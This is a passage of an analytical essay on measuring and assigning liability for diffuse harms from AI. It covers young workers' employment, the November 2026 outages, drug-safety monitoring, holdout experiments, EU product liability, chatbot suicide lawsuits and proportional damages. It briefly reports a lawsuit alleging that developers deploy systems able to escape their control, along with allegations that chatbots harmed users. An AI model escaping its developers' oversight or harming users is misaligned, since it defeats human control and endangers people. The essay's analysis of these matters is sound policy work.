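α is the firm's usual number of workers in each group, and β is the effect of anything that hit the whole firm that month, such as losing a big customer. γ is the remaining change in employment in the more exposed occupations relative to the least exposed ones. In the first version of the paper, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent in relative terms since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations showed no such fall. A study from the same Stanford laboratory in August 2026 put the shortfall for young workers at about 19 percent, according to Faisal.

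Studies of the whole economy have found much less. In October 2025 the Budget Lab at Yale reported no discernible disruption of the American labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Goldman's analysts wrote in August 2026 that the effects were visible but "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers". *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market.

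Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger found in 2025 that when American firms adopted generative AI, their junior employment fell relative to other firms', mostly because they hired fewer people rather than because they dismissed more. A count of layoffs leaves out graduates who were never hired, so it can miss most of AI's effect on employment. It can also overstate the layoffs AI caused, because companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

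The affected group is also small. Suppose a country has 160 million workers, and without AI 3 million of them would be aged 22 to 25 and in highly exposed jobs. A 19 percent shortfall is 570,000 jobs, or less than 0.4 percent of total employment. Even if everyone missing from those jobs were unemployed, the unemployment rate would rise by less than half a percentage point, and it often moves that much in a year for other reasons.

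Many of them will have other jobs, which creates another problem. Take 200 young people, half in occupations exposed to AI and half in others. If AI leads ten of them to become electricians instead of programmers, the exposed group will have 90 people and the other group 110. Employment in exposed occupations will have fallen by 18 percent relative to the rest, although all 200 people still have work. This is the same missing intercept problem, with occupations in place of towns.

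It's also possible that something other than AI widened the gap. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed jobs, had hired heavily during the pandemic. Comparing workers within the same firm removes much of the effect of these factors, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out technology firms and computing jobs. But a firm might cut back on junior staff in particular for reasons unrelated to AI, and that would show up in their results as an effect of AI. On balance, the evidence that AI has reduced hiring of young people in some occupations seems fairly good. AI's effect on total employment so far is unknown but probably small.

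Young workers may not be the only ones affected. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports that Goldman's study of people who lost their jobs found that those aged 35 and over were hurt most. Goldman's study measured what happens to people after they lose a job, while the Stanford study measured how many people have jobs, so both findings can be true.

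Attributing job losses to AI may get harder in the next recession. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* that companies have historically saved layoffs from automation for downturns. Suppose a firm could replace 100 clerks with software in 2026 but waits until a recession in 2028 to dismiss them. Someone looking only at the timing would blame the recession, but without the software the firm would have rehired the clerks in 2030. To detect such cases, researchers would need to know when each firm started using which software and for what work, and hardly anyone records that. Hosseini and Lichtinger had to infer it from firms' job advertisements for staff to introduce AI.

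### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

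The Associated Press also described an indirect route. AI has become good at finding security flaws in software, organisations are rushing to patch them, and a hurried patch can itself break something. The director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. This is fairly strong evidence about that one case, since the government presumably knows which change broke its own system, but weak evidence about the other four.

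AI can lead to more outages without malfunctioning. Suppose that 1 percent of patches cause an outage, and that AI finds enough flaws to raise the number of patches from 1,000 a month to 3,000. Outages rise from 10 a month to 30, although each patch is as safe as before. An investigator who examined any of the 30 would find that an engineer had made an ordinary mistake and that the AI had correctly identified the flaw being patched. If engineers also hurry, so that 1.5 percent of patches cause an outage, there will be 45 outages a month.

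The registers would treat most such outages as irrelevant. Atherton and McGregor's guide excludes temporary loss of a service unless it has serious consequences, and warns editors not to treat the number of complaints as proof of harm. The grounding of flights would probably be serious enough, but an editor would still need a source linking it to AI.

A cluster of outages is weak evidence of a common cause unless we know how often outages happen without one. If outages as large as these five occur independently and average one a week, the chance of five or more in a given week is about 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17 percent. If they average one every two weeks, the chance of such a week in a year falls to about 0.9 percent. The November cluster is therefore either mildly or very surprising, depending on a base rate that nobody seems to have measured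 consistently.

The baseline for harm is just as important. Without AI, organisations would have installed fewer patches, but the flaws would still have been there for attackers to find. A full account of the harm would have to subtract the break-ins that the patches prevented, which leave no trace. Organisations could start by recording, for each patch, whether AI had found the flaw, when they installed it and whether anything failed afterwards. Researchers could then at least compare the number and failure rate of patches for flaws found by AI with those for other flaws.

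### Two lessons from drug safety

Medicine has had both kinds of monitoring for decades. In the early 1960s, doctors noticed that babies whose mothers had taken the sedative thalidomide were being born with severely shortened limbs. These deformities are so rare that a few cases were enough to cause concern. Many countries then set up systems for doctors to report suspected side effects, which work much like an AI incident register.

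Regulators can get some statistics out of such reports without knowing how many people take a drug. They calculate a proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = (share of reports on this drug that mention the problem) / (share of reports on all other drugs that mention it).

If 3 percent of reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1 percent for other drugs, the ratio is 3 and the drug deserves a closer look. Editors of AI incident registers could compare chatbots in the same way, for example by the share of reports about each that mention self-harm. But the ratio depends on what people choose to report, and a single famous lawsuit could easily raise it.

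The method also fails when the harm is common. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial found that it roughly doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. Millions of Americans had used it by then. David Graham and colleagues later estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A doctor whose 70-year-old patient had a heart attack had no particular reason to suspect a painkiller. The harm was diffuse, and measuring it required a trial and large sets of medical records.

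In 2007 Congress told the Food and Drug Administration to build a system for finding such harms without waiting for reports. Through that system, Sentinel, the agency can send the same question to many insurers and health systems. For example, it can ask how often new users of one drug have a heart attack compared with new users of another. Each organisation analyses its own records and sends back mainly totals.

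An AI equivalent of Sentinel would be harder to build. Pharmacies record who received which drug and when, and the pill stays the same for years. There is no equivalent record of who used which chatbot, and a company may change the model behind it several times a year. Any harm appears in other data, such as school or hospital records. Much of a social technology's effect could also be on people other than the user, which isn't true of a painkiller.

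### What to record before anything goes wrong

The earlier case studies suggest that an investigator in 2035 would want records from today, the simplest being a dated list of versions and deployments. Braghieri and colleagues relied largely on archived web pages to date Facebook's rollout, and such evidence could easily have been lost. California already requires developers to publish the release date of each new frontier model. This is useful, but researchers can't use a single worldwide date to compare people who had a system with people who didn't yet. For that, they need to know which school districts, hospitals or employers got the system, and when.

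Companies often release new software gradually to catch faults before they reach everyone. They usually choose the order for convenience, which makes the software's effects harder to identify later. If Facebook had chosen the order of colleges at random instead of starting with elite universities, the most serious objection to the campus study would not apply. Randomising the order adds almost no work when a company already plans a gradual release.

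A holdout group goes further. The company picks some users or places at random and keeps them on the old version for a fixed period. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations at the usual threshold, researchers need roughly

n = 16 / d²

people in each group. When the product affects people through their friends, whole communities have to get it or wait together. This raises the number by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each community and ρ is the share of the variation in mental health that lies between communities. The last column assumes communities of 500 people and a ρ of 0.02.

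| Effect, standard deviations | People per group, chosen individually | People per group, chosen by community |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 440 | 4,900 |
| 0.085 | 2,200 | 24,000 |
| 0.02 | 40,000 | 440,000 |

The middle row is the effect that Braghieri and colleagues found in their study of 775 colleges. Detecting it would take about 49 communities in each group, so a large company could run a convincing test of its next product on a small fraction of its users. No academic could do this alone, because only the company controls who gets the product.

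Someone also has to measure the harm before the release, and keep measuring it in the same way. Changes in survey wording and hospital coding have made the figures for young people's mental health harder to interpret. It's better if a health agency or university does this, since a company might not choose to measure the outcomes that make its product look worst. Experiments that a company runs privately, as Meta did with Project Mercury, aren't enough either. Outside researchers would need access to the data and a promise, made before anyone has seen the results, that they can publish them.

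After a serious incident, the AI Act requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. But a diffuse harm has no incident to trigger this rule, and the company may have deleted the old model before anyone suspects a problem. Keeping a copy of every widely used version would let researchers test it years later, even if they could not recreate the conditions in which people used it.

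### Cost, privacy and the people left waiting

Keeping a log of versions costs little, but a holdout can be expensive. If a feature earns $10 per user a year, keeping it from 100,000 people for a year costs the company $1 million, plus the work of maintaining two versions. That is a lot for a start-up but not for the largest companies, so it would make sense to ask for holdouts only when a product is about to reach tens of millions of people. Companies may also worry that a holdout will give plaintiffs evidence to use against them.

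Privacy is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. If the release date varied by school district, the company would only have to publish a list of districts and dates. Health agencies already have rates of illness by district, so nobody would need to link a child's conversations to her medical records. Researchers would need individual records to study who is most vulnerable. Sentinel is a decent model for that work because most of the data stay with the organisations that hold them.

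Many people also see holdouts as unfair. In 2014, researchers caused an outcry when they revealed that Facebook had altered the feeds of almost 700,000 users, without asking them, to see whether this changed the emotions in their posts. Michelle Meyer and colleagues found in 2019 that people often object to an experiment comparing two policies even when they would accept either policy for everyone. This objection is strange when applied to a new technology, because releasing an untested product to everybody at once exposes more people to the same risk, and teaches the company less, than an experiment would.

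Randomly withholding an update is much harder to justify when there's already good reason to think the new version is better. It would be wrong to withhold a security patch from randomly chosen hospitals, or an AI system already shown to catch more cancers. Even then, a short delay may be unavoidable because engineers can't update everything in one day, and a lottery is a fair way to decide who goes first. For most consumer products, nobody knows whether the new version is better for people, so a test is worthwhile. Independent monitors should be able to end the test early if one group is clearly doing worse, as they can in drug trials.

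### When everyone adopts at once

Freddie Mac's rules and Facebook both spread slowly enough to leave comparison groups for a while. ChatGPT was available in much of the world on the day of its release in November 2022 and, by one widely quoted estimate, had 100 million users two months later. If nearly everyone has a product after one year and a harm takes three years to appear, no comparison group will be left when it does.

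People who don't use chatbots make a poor comparison group because they chose not to, and they probably differ from users in age, work and much else. Countries that block a product could provide a better comparison. Italy's data protection authority forced ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks in spring 2023. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools to bypass the block. Researchers won't learn much about slow effects on employment or mental health from a ban that people can evade within days.

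Many AI products are built on the same few models, so an update can reach thousands of companies overnight. As with shared underwriting rules, outcomes may then change in many places at once, and a comparison between those places would not detect the effect.

If nearly everyone already uses a product, researchers can still vary how much people use it or which version they get. For example, they could give randomly selected people free access to a more capable model. Those people would use it more, and the random selection would serve as an instrument, as lenders' old ties to Freddie Mac did. This would measure the effect of extra use on people who use the model more because it is free. It would not measure the effect of chatbots' arrival on everybody. Researchers could have estimated that effect much more easily if a few hundred randomly chosen towns had got chatbots a year or two late.

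## What the methods imply for AI liability

Better records would help researchers measure a diffuse harm, but a person who wants compensation generally also has to show that she suffered a kind of damage the law recognises, and that a company's carelessness or a defect in its product caused it. Many of the diffuse harms people fear from AI are not legally recognised damage, so a claim would fail even if researchers could measure the harm.

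### What a European claimant must prove

The revised Product Liability Directive (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, *Directive on liability for defective products*, 2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable, meaning they must pay for damage from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to pass matching national laws (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

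The directive counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats their developers as manufacturers. AI systems already on the market stay under the 1985 rules unless an update or their own continued learning changes them substantially. Information is not a product, so a company might argue that a chatbot's answer, like the text of an e-book, isn't one either. But under the directive, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

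Recognised damage consists of death, personal injury, property damage, and loss of data that the owner does not use for work. Psychological injury counts if it is medically recognised. Pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not result from injury or from damage to property or data, does not count.

| Suspected harm from AI | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| Depression | Yes, if medically recognised |
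| Higher house prices or rents | No, because the loss is purely economic |
| Fewer jobs for young programmers | No, for the same reason |
| Discrimination in lending | Not by itself, though other laws may cover it |
| Weaker critical thinking | Probably not, without a recognised injury |
| A catastrophe that has not happened | No, because there is no damage yet |

A household that overpaid for its home because of mortgage software would therefore get nothing. It might also have sued too late, because the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, and Loan Prospector came out thirteen years before the 2008 crisis. The limit is 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

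A claimant who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, including summaries that the company has to compile from its own records. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. Disclosure could give claimants the release dates and usage logs that researchers often lack, but it cannot provide experimental results if the company never ran an experiment.

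Courts must also presume causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. They must do the same if technical or scientific complexity makes causation excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. The directive gives machine learning as an example of such complexity, and claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

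These presumptions help most when nobody can explain what a machine did. Suppose a medical AI recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and the patient dies. The family doesn't need to explain why the model made the mistake. The presumptions help less when a chatbot slightly raises the risk of depression, because most depressed users would have been depressed anyway. A claimant can't show that the chatbot probably caused their depression, and the company can use the same statistics to rebut a presumption.

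A company also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available while it controlled the product. This defence could protect a company for years if its product's harm is spread across many people, since such harm is hard to detect without a large study. The defence weakens once such a study appears, because a company still controls software it can update. Member states may remove the defence for specific types of product.

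If several companies are liable for the same damage, the claimant can collect all of it from any one of them. She doesn't need Shapley values, because the companies can argue about their shares afterwards.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on carelessness. It would have covered any damage that national law recognised, including discrimination. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims of diffuse harm probably lost little, because they would still have had to prove that an AI system's behaviour caused their damage. The proposal would have let courts presume that the company's fault led to that behaviour.

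### Suits over one person's injury

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The case never reached a jury. In January 2026 the two sides agreed to settle and the court dismissed the suit, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the companies also agreed to settle several similar suits, and that the filings contain no admission of liability.

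The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), they argue that ChatGPT was a defective product because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. OpenAI has replied that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot repeatedly urged him to seek help.

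In early 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered the Raines' case coordinated with about a dozen others, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more suits in October and expect them to join the same proceeding. Coordination makes it cheaper to investigate shared questions, such as how OpenAI tested its model, but each family still has to prove what caused its own loss.

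People who sue chatbot companies have one advantage over those who sue social media companies, because a transcript records exactly what the product told the user. In October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If the transcript contains the schedule and other records show that she followed it, the causal chain from the advice to her death is short. Causation is harder to prove in suicide cases, because a transcript cannot show what a despairing teenager would have done without the chatbot.

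Even proof of causation may not be enough to establish liability. OpenAI has asked a federal court to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Governments can avoid some of these difficulties. Eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026. Their complaints mention harm to users' critical thinking, a very diffuse harm, but Bernard and Hendrix report that the main charge is making unfounded claims of safety. A state could win on that charge without measuring any effect on critical thinking.

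### The suit to halt frontier development

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI company from developing or deploying new AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the complaint calls five practices unlawful, including getting AI systems to improve themselves and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

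The nonprofits rely on California's unfair competition law, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports their claim that they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of the companies' models. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association that had spent staff time opposing an insurer's policy. So to get into court, the nonprofits need only trace some of their own spending to the companies, which is far easier than tracing a teenager's depression to an app.

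The order they want is much harder to justify, because it depends on a forecast. The complaint cites the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at 1 in 4. That estimate covers AI as a whole, but the effect of an order depends on what other developers do. If the risk were 25 percent with all developers continuing and 20 percent with only these five stopping, the order would remove 5 percentage points, and an order against just one of the five might remove 1. The risk could even rise if less careful developers took the lead. A 5-point reduction in the risk of a catastrophe would still be enormously valuable, but a judge would have to estimate it without any past catastrophe to learn from.

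### RealPage and the rent that tenants would have paid

Competition law already lets people recover a diffuse economic loss from software. RealPage sells a program that recommends rents to landlords. Tenants, several states and the US Justice Department accused it of using competing landlords' private data to keep rents high. Each tenant's loss is

overcharge = actual rent − but-for rent,

where the but-for rent is what she would have paid without the unlawful conduct.

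If the software raised rents throughout a building, everyone who signed a lease there paid too much. A tenant therefore doesn't have to prove that she was among the few people harmed, as a depressed teenager does. The amount is still uncertain, but American courts are fairly lenient about that. The Supreme Court held in 1946 that once plaintiffs have proved that an antitrust violation injured them, a jury may make a "just and reasonable estimate" of the damage.

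The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim estimated the overcharge by modelling what tenants would pay for different apartments. They then calculated what landlords would charge if each maximised its own profit, and what they would charge if users of the same kind of software set rents jointly. Actual rents fitted joint pricing better. The overcharge came to about $25 a month on each of 4.2 million apartments, or roughly $1.3 billion a year. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put it at $70 a month and $3.8 billion for 2023. Both estimates depend on their models, because nobody observed what rents would have been without joint pricing.

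Calder-Wang and Kim also found that landlords using the software raised rents faster when demand was strong and cut them faster when it was weak. Some of the increase during a boom could therefore come from better information rather than from coordination. Suppose an apartment rents for $1,500 but would have rented for $1,450 without the software, and for $1,480 if the software had used only public data and the landlord's own. The software raised the rent by $50, but only $20 of that came from using competitors' private data. If only that use was unlawful, the tenant's overcharge is $20.

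RealPage says that its software also recommends lower rents, that landlords are free to reject its advice, and that a housing shortage causes high rents. A shortage can explain high rents without explaining why they are more consistent with joint pricing than with competition. Rejected advice is evidence against the software having a large effect on rents, unless landlords mostly reject recommendations to lower them.

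By October 2025, more than two dozen landlords had agreed to pay tenants a total of over $141 million. The next month, RealPage settled with the Justice Department without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. The settlement limits its use of competitors' data.

Buyers who paid more for houses because of Loan Prospector would have suffered much the same kind of loss as RealPage's tenants. But nobody has shown that the new lending rules came from an unlawful agreement, so even a perfect measurement of the price increase would not give those buyers an antitrust claim.

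### A common illness made 10 percent more common

Suppose that 10 million people use an AI model for a year, and that 10 percent of them would have become depressed without it. The model raises their risk by a tenth, to 11 percent. Of the 1.1 million who become depressed, 100,000 do so because of the model. If it protects nobody, the probability of causation for a typical depressed user is

0.1 / 1.1 = 9 percent.

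On these figures, no claimant can show that the model more likely than not made her ill. If each illness does $20,000 of harm, the model causes $2 billion of harm and its maker pays nothing. Even showing that the risk had risen by a tenth would take a randomised trial with about 15,000 people in each group.

More detailed evidence could change the result. Suppose the company's logs show that all 100,000 extra cases were among 500,000 people who talked to the model late into the night. About 50,000 of these people would have been depressed anyway, so 150,000 are depressed, and the probability of causation for each of them is 67 percent. They could all win, while the other 950,000 depressed users would have no case. Claimants therefore have good reason to ask for usage logs. But if the extra risk is spread evenly over all users, disclosure will not identify the victims.

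### Remedies and the attribution each one needs

The table applies the main remedies to this example, assuming an evenly spread risk.

| Remedy | What someone must show about causation | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Carelessness probably made this person ill | Nothing |
| Strict product liability | A defect probably made this person ill | Nothing |
| Shares by market | This kind of product probably made this person ill, whoever made it | Nothing |
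| Shares by risk | How much the product raises the risk | $1,818 for each depressed user |
| Compensation fund | Roughly how much harm the product does in total | Perhaps a $200 levy per user |
| Fine for conduct | Nothing about illness | Depends on what the company did |
| Weil's punitive damages | One injury a court can compensate, and the risk of a much larger one | Nothing, because no claimant wins |

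Strict liability, often proposed for harm from AI, would make no difference to these claimants. It removes only the need to prove carelessness, and their claims fail because they cannot prove causation.

Dividing liability by market share can give very different results from dividing it by risk. Suppose three companies each have 10 million users. A's model raises the rate of depression among its users from 10 to 12 percent, B's raises it from 10 to 11 percent, and C's has no effect. A has then caused 200,000 cases, B 100,000 and C none. Dividing by market share would charge each company for 100,000 cases, so C would pay for harm it did not cause and A would pay for only half of the harm it caused. Market share suited the anti-miscarriage drug DES because the companies' pills were essentially the same, whereas AI models differ from one another and can change with every update.

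Assigning shares by risk would make the company in the main example pay $2 billion, which is the harm it caused. But if it costs a claimant $5,000 to bring a case worth $1,818, nobody will sue alone. Proportional liability for small risks therefore requires collective lawsuits or a fund.

The United States created such a fund for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits had driven several manufacturers out of the market. The money comes from a tax on each dose of 75 cents for every disease it protects against. Families do not have to prove that anyone was careless, and if a listed injury begins within a set time after vaccination, officials presume that the vaccine caused it. That presumption works for a rare reaction within hours of an injection, but it would work badly for depression. A fund that presumed a chatbot had caused every case of depression among its users would pay for eleven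 cases for every one the chatbot caused.

A fund can also pay in proportion to the probability of causation. A British scheme for nuclear workers with cancer makes partial payments when that probability is at least 20 percent and full payments when it is at least 50 percent. Someone with a probability of 9 percent would get nothing. The revised European directive allows member states to set up schemes, preferably without public money, for victims who cannot recover from any company, but these only cover damage caused by a defective product. For an illness like depression, it may make more sense to spend a levy on treatment for everyone who needs it than to try to identify the 100,000 victims.

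Fines for conduct are the easiest remedy to apply, but like consumer-protection penalties, they may bear little relation to the harm.

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, is concerned with catastrophes too large for any company to pay for or any insurer to cover. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. In 2024 he proposed that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller injury in a way that could have been catastrophic. He also wants courts to apply strict liability to dangerous AI development and governments to require insurance.

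Suppose that deploying a system carries a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 million. Suppose it also has a 1 percent chance of a related accident that does $5 million of damage. To make the company face the full $10 million in advance, a court would charge it

$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

in punitive damages if the smaller accident happened. Weil would award most in cases where preventing the small accident would also have done most to prevent the large one.

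The proposal works well for harm that no lawsuit could compensate afterwards, but a jury would have to estimate a one-in-a-million risk, and the damages would be proportional to that estimate. American law would also have to change. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and the Supreme Court has indicated that they should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. In this example they would be 200 times the compensation. The proposal also does little about diffuse harm, because it depends on an injury that somebody can prove.

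### The case for wider liability

Under the usual rule, the maker of the model that causes depression has no financial reason to fix it. Suppose a $100 million redesign would prevent half of the 100,000 extra cases. That would spare users $1 billion of harm, but the company would be $100 million worse off. If it had to pay for the harm in proportion to the risk, the redesign would save it a net $900 million. A company that cared only about profit would then make the change without waiting for a regulator to discover the problem.

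The company is also usually the only one that can cheaply find out whether its product has raised users' risk. It could run the necessary trial on 30,000 of its 10 million users. Users who don't know that their risk has gone up by a tenth can't protect themselves or ask for a lower price.

Proportional payments would be poor compensation because they would mostly go to people who would have been depressed anyway. But they would give the company the same reason to take account of the harm as paying only the people it harmed, because the company would pay the same total.

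### The case against it

A company that pays for all the harm from its product but collects only part of the benefit may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. Suppose the model's help is worth $5 billion a year to its users, who pay $1 billion for it, and the service costs nothing to run. If the company had to pay for $2 billion of harm a year, it would shut the service down, destroying a net benefit of $3 billion. It could try raising its price, but that is difficult when the product is free or when much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers. The vaccine makers' withdrawals in the 1980s show that this can happen.

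Holding companies liable only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented answers much of this objection. The maker of the depressing model would spend $100 million on the redesign, owe nothing for the cases it could not prevent, and stay in business. A court would need to know how much harm the better design would have avoided, which is harder to determine than whether the product does harm at all. But a company can measure the difference by randomly assigning users to the two designs.

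Companies will also say that if they withdraw a product, users will move to a rival's. That is a strong reason not to expect much from a lawsuit that stops a single company, but a weaker objection to an industry-wide rule, because every rival would face the same liability and have the same reason to make its product safer. Developers beyond the reach of the courts would still be a problem, as they would for the nonprofits in California.

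Measurement error may be the most serious objection to proportional liability for small risks. If the true relative risk is 1.1 but a flawed study finds 1.2, the company in the example owes about $3.7 billion instead of $2 billion. If the study finds 1.0, it owes nothing. Surveys of social media users can easily be wrong by that much, because unhappy people may use the product more. Such liability therefore seems reasonable only where the estimate comes from a randomised trial or an unusually good natural experiment.

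That restriction gives companies a reason not to run trials, since a company without a trial could not owe anything. Meta stopped its research after an experiment suggested that Facebook made people feel worse. Legislators could remove this incentive by requiring a trial before a product reaches tens of millions of people, or by charging a fixed levy per user to companies that refuse to run one. Either would work better if the company paid less for harm it found, published and fixed quickly than for harm outsiders had to uncover.
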